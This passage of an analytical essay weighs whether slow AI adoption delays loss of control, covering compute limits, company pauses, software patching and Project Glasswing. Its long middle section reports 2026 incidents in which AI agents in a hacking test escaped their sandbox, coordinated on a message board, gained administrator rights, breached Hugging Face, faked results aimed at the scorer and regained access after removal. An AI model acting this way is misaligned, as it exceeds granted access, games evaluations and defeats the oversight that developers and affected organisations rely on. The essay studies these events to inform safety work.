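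In these cases the researcher had chosen badly, so a model had a good chance of doing better. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement between models is probably real, but a model that is good at avoiding researchers' mistakes may still make many different ones.

Anthropic argues that good judgement about which problems to work on may matter less than people think, because ideas that change the whole field come years apart and most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says that even if models never learn to choose problems well, each researcher will direct far more work than before. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading for a future in which people still set the direction and efficiency gains compound. It also considers a more extreme future possible, in which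 models design their own successors and the pace depends on how much computing power they have.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. To find out whether a new training method works, they have to train a model with it, which occupies expensive chips. If waiting for such experiments takes up 30% of a project, then instant coding, instant analysis and perfect judgement would make the project only about 3.3 times faster. OpenAI calls computing power a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its active experimenters ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, but its supply of computing power had also grown a lot, so the record wasn't due to better agents alone.

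Better software lets a company do more research with a fixed supply of chips. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* mentions one method from *AI 2027*, in which AI researchers watch experiments closely and stop the unpromising ones early. Another method is to make the training code more efficient. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these results as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how inefficient the original program was. Large training runs presumably have much less inefficiency left to remove, because they are so expensive that saving even a tenth of the cost would justify hiring someone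 to do it.

A misaligned system would also have to wait for experiments. This is a better argument for delay than the history of electricity because it applies even to the first company to have the model. That company still has to run the experiments, and it can buy more chips only as fast as manufacturers supply them. It is unclear how long the wait would be, because nobody outside the companies knows how much research a more capable system could do with the chips they already own.

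The company can also stop the work itself. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it added restrictions on Astra, a model that it thought might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training runs OpenAI analysed, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

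An AI company can evidently slow down its most dangerous model within days if it has a reason to, but a hidden misaligned system would try not to give the company that reason. The restrictions also redirected research more than they reduced it. OpenAI concludes that the computing power freed by new controls will go to other uses, and that any discussion of the pace of AI has to account for this.

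### Can a company build strong AGI in the lab?

Narayanan and Kapoor's more fundamental objection is that faster research inside a company would not eventually produce the system that a two-year scenario needs. In the joint statement, they describe strong AGI as a property of a system and its environment together. In their view, a model can't be good at every job in the abstract, only at jobs as they exist in actual hospitals, courts and factories, and it can learn those only by doing them.

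Their argument starts from the gap between capability and reliability. A model can learn chess by playing itself because the rules are fixed, a game costs almost nothing and the result is clear. It can't learn to run a hospital department that way, because much of the relevant knowledge is unwritten. Companies may also refuse to share their data, or the law may forbid it. Some knowledge doesn't exist yet, such as the effects of a new drug or economic policy. Getting it requires experiments on people, and society will limit how fast those can go. Each improvement then has to wait until the previous version has been in use for a while.

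If this is right, recursive self-improvement would run into a limit outside the company, because a better design can't by itself supply knowledge that can only be gained from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project replies, as it does about self-driving cars, that future AI may need much less experience than current AI. People differ greatly in how much they learn from a few examples, and the project sees no reason AI should stop at the human level. It treats social knowledge as a skill like any other. Some people understand society very well from reading history and talking to others, with hardly any formal experiments. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a system that learned efficiently enough might learn a great deal from them.

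This answers the claim that progress must take decades, but part of the problem remains. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that language models already learn efficiently from examples in a prompt, though only for a limited set of tasks, and that there may be no single breakthrough that extends this to all tasks. More efficient learning also cannot extract information that the data does not contain. For example, a billion chatbot conversations about a hospital might not reveal why the night staff ignore a particular alarm.

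Anthropic's results show the problem on a small scale. In April 2026 it gave Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people chose the question and the scoring. As Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted, the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly from this tidy experiment to the messier setting of the large models that Anthropic sells.

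However, the company could then test the next method on the large models without any customers. AI research is unusual because most of what it works with in practice, including the codebase, the training runs and the researchers, is inside the company. Its experiments also usually produce a numerical result. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that defenders of short timelines would make this case for coding, and would add that an AI that became superb at coding might gain general skills that carried over to other fields. The carry-over is speculative, but companies clearly can get this feedback on AI research itself.

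The feedback argument is therefore stronger against strong AGI than against loss of control. A misaligned system could do a lot of damage without being able to run a hospital or try a case. It would need to be good at AI research, computer security and hiding its aims, and it can get practice in the first two on its developer's computers. Persuading politicians may require more experience of people, but released chatbots get a great deal of that. If the system's plan also involved factories or laboratories, Narayanan and Kapoor's point would be much stronger.

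Anthropic similarly writes that even full recursive self-improvement would not immediately change how industry produces things or how societies organise themselves. For example, an AI would still have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. For most people, the pace of change would still depend on such bottlenecks, "even if the laboratory upstream runs at the speed of compute". On this view, the lags delay AI's economic effects almost as much as Narayanan and Kapoor think, but the models inside the company keep improving.

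### Secrecy and frequent releases

Both camps agree that outsiders would find it hard to observe rapid progress inside an AI company while the rest of the world changed slowly. Their joint statement grew out of a July 2025 workshop where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. They still disagreed about the effects of automated research. The AI Futures members expected rapid gains, while Narayanan and Kapoor expected a lack of real-world data to limit progress. But all of them wrote that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, because secrecy would prevent oversight and coordination. They wanted information about capabilities, safety methods and incidents to flow quickly out of the companies, and wanted governments to watch for an intelligence explosion. They also agreed that current AI should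 not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as data centres and technology companies.

It is slightly surprising that Narayanan and Kapoor signed this. If risks arose only as AI spread through society, a secret improvement inside one company would not be an emergency. By agreeing that such an improvement might be an emergency, they accept that at least some of the danger could come before diffusion, though they think the explosion is unlikely.

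Outsiders would have trouble detecting an intelligence explosion inside an AI company. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that an extreme one may be difficult to spot or rule out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Companies have started to release more. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI published its figures just as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. But the redactions in METR's report show that disclosure still depends heavily on a company's consent.

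Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, thinks competition makes secret, internal-only deployment less likely. He agrees that a scenario with no competition and only internal deployment would be risky, but he expects several companies to train and release models at a fast pace. Each company would produce a long series of versions, each only modestly different from the one before, rather than one decisive Agent-4. He also expects each version to be better aligned than the last if developers do their job properly.

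Frequent releases would help because outside researchers could test models similar to those the companies were using internally, and no company would be far ahead of the rest. The usual reply is that tests catch some kinds of misalignment and miss others. Over a series of small steps, the models might appear increasingly aligned while the undetected kinds of misalignment got worse, and each company could cite its good test results to justify trusting the next version with more responsibility.

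Barak's argument also depends on companies continuing to release their best models promptly. The faster research moves, the further a delay puts public models behind internal ones. At the pace METR measured, a model that a company kept to itself for six months would end up ahead of the public version by almost a year of progress at the 2024 and 2025 rate.

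## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

In July 2026, agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Most of this activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. This is probably the best-documented case of an AI gaining unauthorised access to another organisation's systems, so it is the closest to a direct test of whether slow adoption hinders loss of control.

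### From a test to an intrusion

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full capabilities. It ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that was meant to have no internet connection and no contact with other agents. The agents got out through an internal package service that they could use to install software.

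Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the incident on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports the test creators' estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some had large enough budgets to run for days.

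The first signs of trouble had appeared in May. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent in a training run that needed a missing file and left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. They used login details that OpenAI had given them for installing software, and within two weeks some had also found a way onto the internet. In this small example, agents went from using access they had been given to gaining access without authorisation.

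An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On June 26 agents gained administrator rights over the package service, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On July 4 the service failed under the agents' traffic. OpenAI then found the compromise, blocked the route the agents had used, and restarted its cyber tests on July 7.

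The next evening an agent set up a new message board. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, with one agent handing out hundreds of assignments. On July 10 an agent found the login details of Hugging Face users exposed online. By the following afternoon, about 65 hours after the first message on the board, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. About 95% of them ran on the unreleased model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The agents copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other data.

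The two accounts differ a little on why the agents did it. OpenAI says they were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think they were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained in the wrong way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI agrees that most of them had the flag by then, which makes Wijk and colleagues' explanation more plausible.

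The evidence about the agents' motives is weaker than the evidence about the main events, which OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed from separate records that matched. The investigators had six days to review about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained commands or results that agents had faked, apparently in small experiments aimed at the scorer.

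### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and cut the agents off on July 13, although many had stopped running the day before, for reasons the investigators could not establish. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data.

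By then agents had moved on to OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator control of a research cluster, which set off an alert on July 19. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, they learned that the two companies had probably been investigating the same attackers. OpenAI announced this on July 21. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several earlier signs and failed to act on others.

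Other cases soon came to light. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes a Claude agent that tried to manipulate people into giving it access, known as social engineering, during cyber tests that Britain's AI Security Institute had permitted. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* lists later discoveries involving a German wiki, a gym booking website and an Australian government healthcare site, none of which involved significant damage. In the Australian case, agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on June 18, and the government learned of it on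 September 10.

| What the agents did | Date | Days until somebody noticed | Days until disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left the first notes for one another at OpenAI | May 12 | About 14 (an OpenAI team) | 106 at most (the public) |
| Took administrator control of OpenAI's package service | June 26 | 1 (first alert), 9 (OpenAI recognised the compromise) | 10 (the service's developer) |
| Broke into Hugging Face | July 11 | 2 at most (Hugging Face), 9 (OpenAI) | 5 (by Hugging Face), 10 (by OpenAI) |
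| Breached three organisations in Anthropic's tests | From April | – | 91 to 120 after the earliest breach |
| Accessed the Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | – | 84 (the Australian government) |

The last two rows give only the time until disclosure, so they don't show how long the activity went unnoticed. Hugging Face is also a technically skilled company, and a gym booking site would probably take longer to notice an intruder.

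Nine days is short compared with two years, but it was more than three times as long as the agents had taken to reach Hugging Face's servers after their first message. These agents were also conspicuous, because they had caused an outage and written down much of their reasoning. A system trying to stay hidden would presumably have been harder to find.

OpenAI thinks it could have been much faster. It already used monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of trouble during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after learning what the agents had done.

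### An intrusion without adoption

Hugging Face could not have adopted the model that broke into its systems, because OpenAI wasn't offering it to anyone. Slow adoption therefore gave Hugging Face no protection, and the events of July 11 could have gone ahead unchanged even if companies had been twice as slow to bring AI into their work. The Australian government's portal was likewise open to attack whether or not any official used AI.

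The agents depended on technologies that had already spread. They needed an internet connection, passwords that people had carelessly left in public, and flaws in software that other organisations were running. They also used a computer that a customer of another company, Modal, had rented for a similar test. Businesses took decades to move their work onto connected computers, but the agents could take advantage of that at once. Slow diffusion might still have protected an offline target, but the technology that was slow to spread would then be the internet rather than AI.

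The one adopter that did matter was OpenAI. It gave the agents computing power, tools and shared login details, and it decided which safeguards to apply. It turned off the filters against hacking and ran the agents without the standing instructions and automatic reviews that customers' agents have. OpenAI later found that its ordinary ChatGPT set-up could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100.

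That is reassuring for customers, although a hundredth of 700 agents is still seven. The true effect could be much larger or smaller, because agents recruited one another and a board with few users might never have grown. The finding is less reassuring about models used inside the companies that develop them. Developers have to remove some safeguards to find out how dangerous a model is, so the newest models may run with the weakest protection when their developers know least about them, and containing them then depends on the sandbox.

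### What the agents did not do

None of this was loss of control in the strict sense, because the agents were still running on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could switch them off. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, they had reached the internet but had not copied themselves out. OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By July 23 it had shut down the work it knew of that used this family of models and locked away their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It found and shut down one more version on July 29.

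The published examples don't show agents trying to avoid being shut down. When Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, one planned to wait and another posted on the message board that the login no longer worked. Earlier, several had volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, because the results might help the others. A system mainly pursuing its own survival would be unlikely to do that, though willingness to sacrifice for the group could make a large number of agents harder to stop.

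There is also no evidence of a plan to gain power over people. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents did collect a lot of access. OpenAI writes that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to gather login details and information that might be useful to the collective. They did all this only to pass a test. An AI with larger aims would also want access that might be useful later, so the incident is evidence that current models have some of the skills such an AI would need and will sometimes use them without permission.

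A few agents refused to join the attack, and one wrote that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board before the attack joined in, often after noting that it went beyond their task. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

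The agents' access to OpenAI's own systems was harder to remove than any individual agent. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator rights. The incident still falls far short of Sable's escape in Yudkowsky and Soares's story. It makes the first break-in of such a story easier to believe, but it is little evidence of whether an AI could then support itself and stay hidden for months.

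### Attackers and the adoption queue

Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted in May 2026 that human attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were replying, in a piece published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, to the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the labour market slowly but was much more worried about its dangers.

Adoption is slow because the adopter has to agree to it and then change its own way of working. An attack requires neither, whoever the attacker is. So as far as unauthorised access goes, their statement should also apply to a misaligned AI, and the Hugging Face case is an example of it.

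The comparison with human criminals isn't perfect. They have computers, bank accounts and homes that OpenAI doesn't control, whereas a misaligned system starts on its developer's machines and depends on them until it gets a copy of itself out. This puts the system in a weaker position than an ordinary gang of hackers. But criminals first have to get hold of a capable model, so keeping such models from the public can delay criminals but not a misaligned model. Narayanan and Kapoor think the delay is a few months at most, because competitors and freely downloadable models catch up.

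Their essay also notes that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical know-how as well as information. A misaligned system would face the same obstacles, and they would probably be harder for it to overcome because it can't handle materials itself. The statement about attackers therefore applies most strongly to harm that a program can do over a network.

If the point does carry over, Narayanan and Kapoor need a different argument against the danger of unauthorised access, and they have one for misuse. They think the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They write that automated tools have been "superhuman" at finding software flaws for years and that anybody can download them, yet defenders used them so well that security improved. They admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that for a time teenagers could bring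 down major websites. This is a serious reply to the worry about AI hackers, but it concerns the relative speed of attack and defence, where slow adoption can hurt the defenders, and it gives no reason to expect decades of warning.

The July incident is harder to reconcile with their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which held that risks arise primarily from deployment rather than development. OpenAI was still developing the model that did most of the damage. If deployment means release to the public, the incident is a counterexample, though a fairly small one, and "primarily" allows exceptions. If deployment means any live connection to the outside world, the incident is consistent with the claim. But OpenAI had tried to prevent that connection and the agents made it themselves, so under that definition the claim no longer implies that people will decide when the risk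 begins.

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay mentioned that an agent might "escape" and copy itself, even from an inconspicuous company. They treated this as a problem of misalignment, separate from ordinary accidents. The speed limits described in the first part of the essay would not slow such an escape.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to the incidents

Narayanan and Kapoor responded at length in September 2026, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. The paper describes two camps that have mostly not engaged with each other's arguments. Many people in AI safety see the incidents as a failure of alignment, which they expect to get worse as models learn to hide their reasoning. Security specialists mostly blame companies for neglecting basic precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the specialists about what went wrong at OpenAI, and think existing control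 methods would have prevented the intrusion. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

But they reject the view that thirty-year-old security practice is enough for AI agents. They call for research into better controls, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and organisational changes so that companies actually adopt those tools. The third request fits the evidence well. OpenAI already had monitors that it now believes would have caught the agents early, but it had not yet extended them to the relevant tests. In this case, an AI company's slow adoption of a safeguard increased the danger.

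The two camps disagree mostly about what comes next. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Optimists can point out that these agents were detectable with known methods. A pessimist could reply that this was largely because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and that there is no guarantee more capable models will. The incident can't settle whether monitoring will improve faster than models learn to evade it.

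### Stopping a model, and starting again

The companies' responses are the best evidence that developers can still intervene. By July 25, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. During its two-week pause in reinforcement learning, it moved staff from other work to security and alignment. On August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays. Anthropic also temporarily stopped some of its training, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic described pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks and halting outside cyber tests.

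So a company can stop its most advanced work when it is alarmed enough, even at considerable expense. A misaligned system in a two-year scenario would have to get past people who have now done this at least once. But such a pause may not last long. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company restarted its largest run on August 28. On September 20, just over three weeks later, an agent in a training run bypassed the limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI responded with a wider pause and said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

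The second pause can support either side. OpenAI caught the agent and stopped the run, which suggests that its monitoring had improved since July. But an agent had again got past controls that the company had just spent weeks strengthening. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that OpenAI disclosed six more instances of unexpected or concerning behaviour and warned that development could not responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer. By then, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all calling for a slower pace. Some observers were sceptical of their reasons because the three seldom agree about regulation.

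OpenAI has also changed who can stop a run and how quickly. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would be much faster than nine days, provided that the monitors raise an alarm and somebody rates it as severe. In June the alarm went off within a day of the agents gaining administrator rights, and investigators correctly identified the test responsible, but they didn't think the activity was serious enough to stop.

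## Software patching: when defenders adopt slowly

Defences, like products, work only where someone has adopted them. OpenAI found this with its monitors, which it had not yet extended to its cyber tests. If adoption is generally as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor think, many defences will be adopted late too. The best-measured example is the security patch, an update that repairs a flaw in a program.

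### From one fix to every machine

Patching begins when somebody finds a flaw and confirms that it is real. They normally report it privately to the program's maintainers, who write and release a fix. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is to publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after the patch if one has been released by then. Meanwhile, everybody who runs the program has to install the patch.

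Many people get their software through an intermediary, which adds a step to patching. In mid-October 2026 the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed a flaw that attackers could use remotely without logging in. Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for their own users, were still working on their fixes on October 31, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

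Installing a patch is often harder than it sounds. Security executives interviewed for IT Brew's *PHP raises questions on how (and when) to patch* said that a company first has to find every copy of the program, then test that the patch doesn't break anything that depends on the program, and afterwards check that no intruder got in before the fix.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the new code with the old to find the flaw. An attacker may then need only one unpatched machine, while the defender has to patch nearly all of them.

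### How long patching takes

Suppose that owners patch half of the remaining machines every 60 days. After *t* days,

share still exposed = (½)^(*t*/60)

After 90 days, about 35% of machines are still exposed. For a company with 1,000 machines, that is about 350, and an attacker who tried ten machines at random would have a 99% chance of hitting at least one exposed machine. It would take almost 600 days, most of a two-year scenario, before the company could expect to have just one exposed machine left.

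Real patching is faster than in the 60-day example for urgent flaws and slower for the rest. Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, which uses older data from more than 500 firms, found that firms took 159 days to fix half of all flaws. Abbasi's *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) followed flaws that attackers were known to be using, starting from the day the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed them. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports scans of web services running PHP, a programming language, after its maintainers fixed two critical flaws on October 21, 2026. The table compares these measurements with the 60-day example. The first row assumes that the 159-day rate stays constant.

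| What owners had to fix | Days | Still exposed | In the 60-day example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws, older data | 90 | 68% | 35% |
| Flaws in use by attackers, 2024 | 28 | 27% | 72% |
| Flaws in use by attackers, 2025 | 28 | 35% | 72% |
| PHP services, October 2026 | 9 | 70% | 90% |

Abbasi works for Qualys, which sells patching tools but also supplied data for Verizon's annual report on security breaches. That report also found that patching got slower in 2025. According to CyberScoop, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Abbasi's median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was only 9 days and had not changed. The most likely reason for the difference is that the 9-day figure counts each machine separately, while the 43-day figure covers the time until an organisation has patched its last machine.

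Organisations fixed more flaws in 2025 than in any earlier year, but the number that needed fixing grew faster. The number of cases involving flaws on CISA's list, counting each affected machine separately, rose from 69 million to 527 million in four years.

The example is too optimistic about the last few machines, because it assumes that owners keep patching at the same rate. In Abbasi's data, about 9% of cases had no near-term prospect of a fix. With PHP, for example, owners patched about 4.3 million services on each of the first two days after the fix came out, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026), and then the pace fell sharply. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* reports that about 24 million services ran versions too old to have an official fixed release. Their owners would have to rebuild PHP from corrected source code, find a supplier with its own fix, or move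 to a newer version, which may mean rewriting the website. As with the steam-powered factories, much of the delay comes from old equipment that still works.

These counts are probably somewhat too high, since some suppliers fix PHP without changing the version number that the scans read. Also, not every exposed machine gets attacked. The trade publication SC Media UK headlined one report *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Entrevue explains that an attacker has to adapt the method to each server's configuration, and the one successful campaign it describes took control of 25 servers.

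But even an owner who patched immediately could have been too late. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports that the first exploitation attempts came four days before the fix. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* reports that the maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years without realizing how serious it was. PHP runs about 70% of websites, but the foundation behind it has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face in July, made the discovery that finally prompted the fix.

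### Who got Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found flaws in every major browser and operating system. To give defenders a head start, the company withheld the model from the public and shared it with about 50 selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

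It made sense to start with companies whose software is widely used, because one repair at Apple or Microsoft can protect many millions of people. Within weeks, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It expected more fixes because most of the 90-day periods had not run out, but some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, though that average presumably leaves out flaws that were still unpatched.

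The expected wave of fixes has not shown up in Anthropic's public records. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws in September. By early November there were 217, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). This is 0.6% of the 37,966 flaws Anthropic said it had found, but most of those had never reached a maintainer. Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the roughly 5,100 confirmed flaws that had reached them.

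Even the 4% figure may make the programme look worse than it is. The records appear to cover open-source scanning, so they would omit most of what partners fixed in their own products, and some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it. Some reports also didn't need a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 of the 45 reports he had received and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities. But sorting out false alarms still takes maintainers' time. Better tools for finding flaws moved the delay to the people who check and repair those flaws, much as coding agents moved it to code reviewers.

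Many defenders had no access to the model at first. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure, didn't have it, although other parts of the government did. At the end of May, the governor of the Bank of England said that British banks had not yet arranged access, according to GARP (2026), a professional body for risk managers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had to wait until June. For the first month, partners had also agreed to keep their findings confidential. Anthropic lifted that restriction in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

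Some of the delay was political. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* (2026) reported that in late April the White House opposed extending access to about 70 more organisations, over concerns about security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic denied the shortage in a statement to Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to around 200. But its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

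### The head start over open models

A restricted release protects people only until somebody else offers a similar model without restrictions. That model will most likely be open-weight, meaning anybody can download, modify and run it without supervision. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

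The shorter figure comes from 70 separate tasks, where the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as a Claude model released four months earlier. The longer one comes mainly from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 matched a Claude model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also warns that the gap does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. A later open model, Kimi K3, was better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at writing attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

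A head start of a few months mainly helps defenders who are already quick. Suppose defenders use a new closed model to find a software flaw, and an open model that can find the same flaw appears four to seven months later. If the maintainers take 90 days to release a fix and owners then patch half of the remaining machines every 60 days, 71% of machines are still exposed after four months and 25% after seven. If the maintainers need only two weeks, the figures fall to 29% and 10%.

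Security researchers are now giving maintainers less time to fix flaws before publishing them. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (November 20, 2026), Google's Project Zero, which helped make 90 days the norm, will cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic will allow 30 days for serious flaws from January 2027, because a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Shorter deadlines put pressure on slow maintainers but leave less time to test patches. Experts and US officials told Reuters that rushed patches had probably caused a recent string of outages at airlines and banks.

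These months would not delay a misaligned model at the company that built it. If defenders were also using that model to search for flaws, it could report most of them and withhold a few.

### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than rely on keeping capable models away from attackers. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that restrictions depend on a single chokepoint and could fail at any time if someone finds a cheaper way to train models. They argue that stronger defences spread protection across many places and help against attacks from any source.

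Their main precedent is the automated bug-finding tools that ended up helping defenders more than attackers. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program many strange inputs until something goes wrong. Defenders funded much of the work on such tools and had deeper access to the systems they were testing. A company can examine and change its own source code, while an outsider often has to work from the finished product.

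The results from Glasswing support this argument where the defender controls the code. Mozilla could test Firefox, repair it and send the new version to its users. Companies using a public Claude model on their own software patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which Anthropic says was largely because they didn't have to go through volunteer maintainers. The argument is weaker for an old PHP server whose owner may not know what software it runs.

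The precedent is also imperfect because a fuzzer typically finds a way to crash a program, and an expert has usually had to turn the crash into a working attack. Mythos Preview can do some of that work. It built an attack on wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, that could have let a criminal forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. A tool like this saves attackers more labour than a fuzzer does, though it can also help defenders write the fix.

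Narayanan and Kapoor think that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and they call Glasswing important but insufficient. They want government to fund AI-assisted security testing for such places, and rewards for experts who find flaws in more than technology companies' products. Such rewards can attract more reports than people can handle. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* says backlogs forced cURL's bug-reward programme and one other to close.

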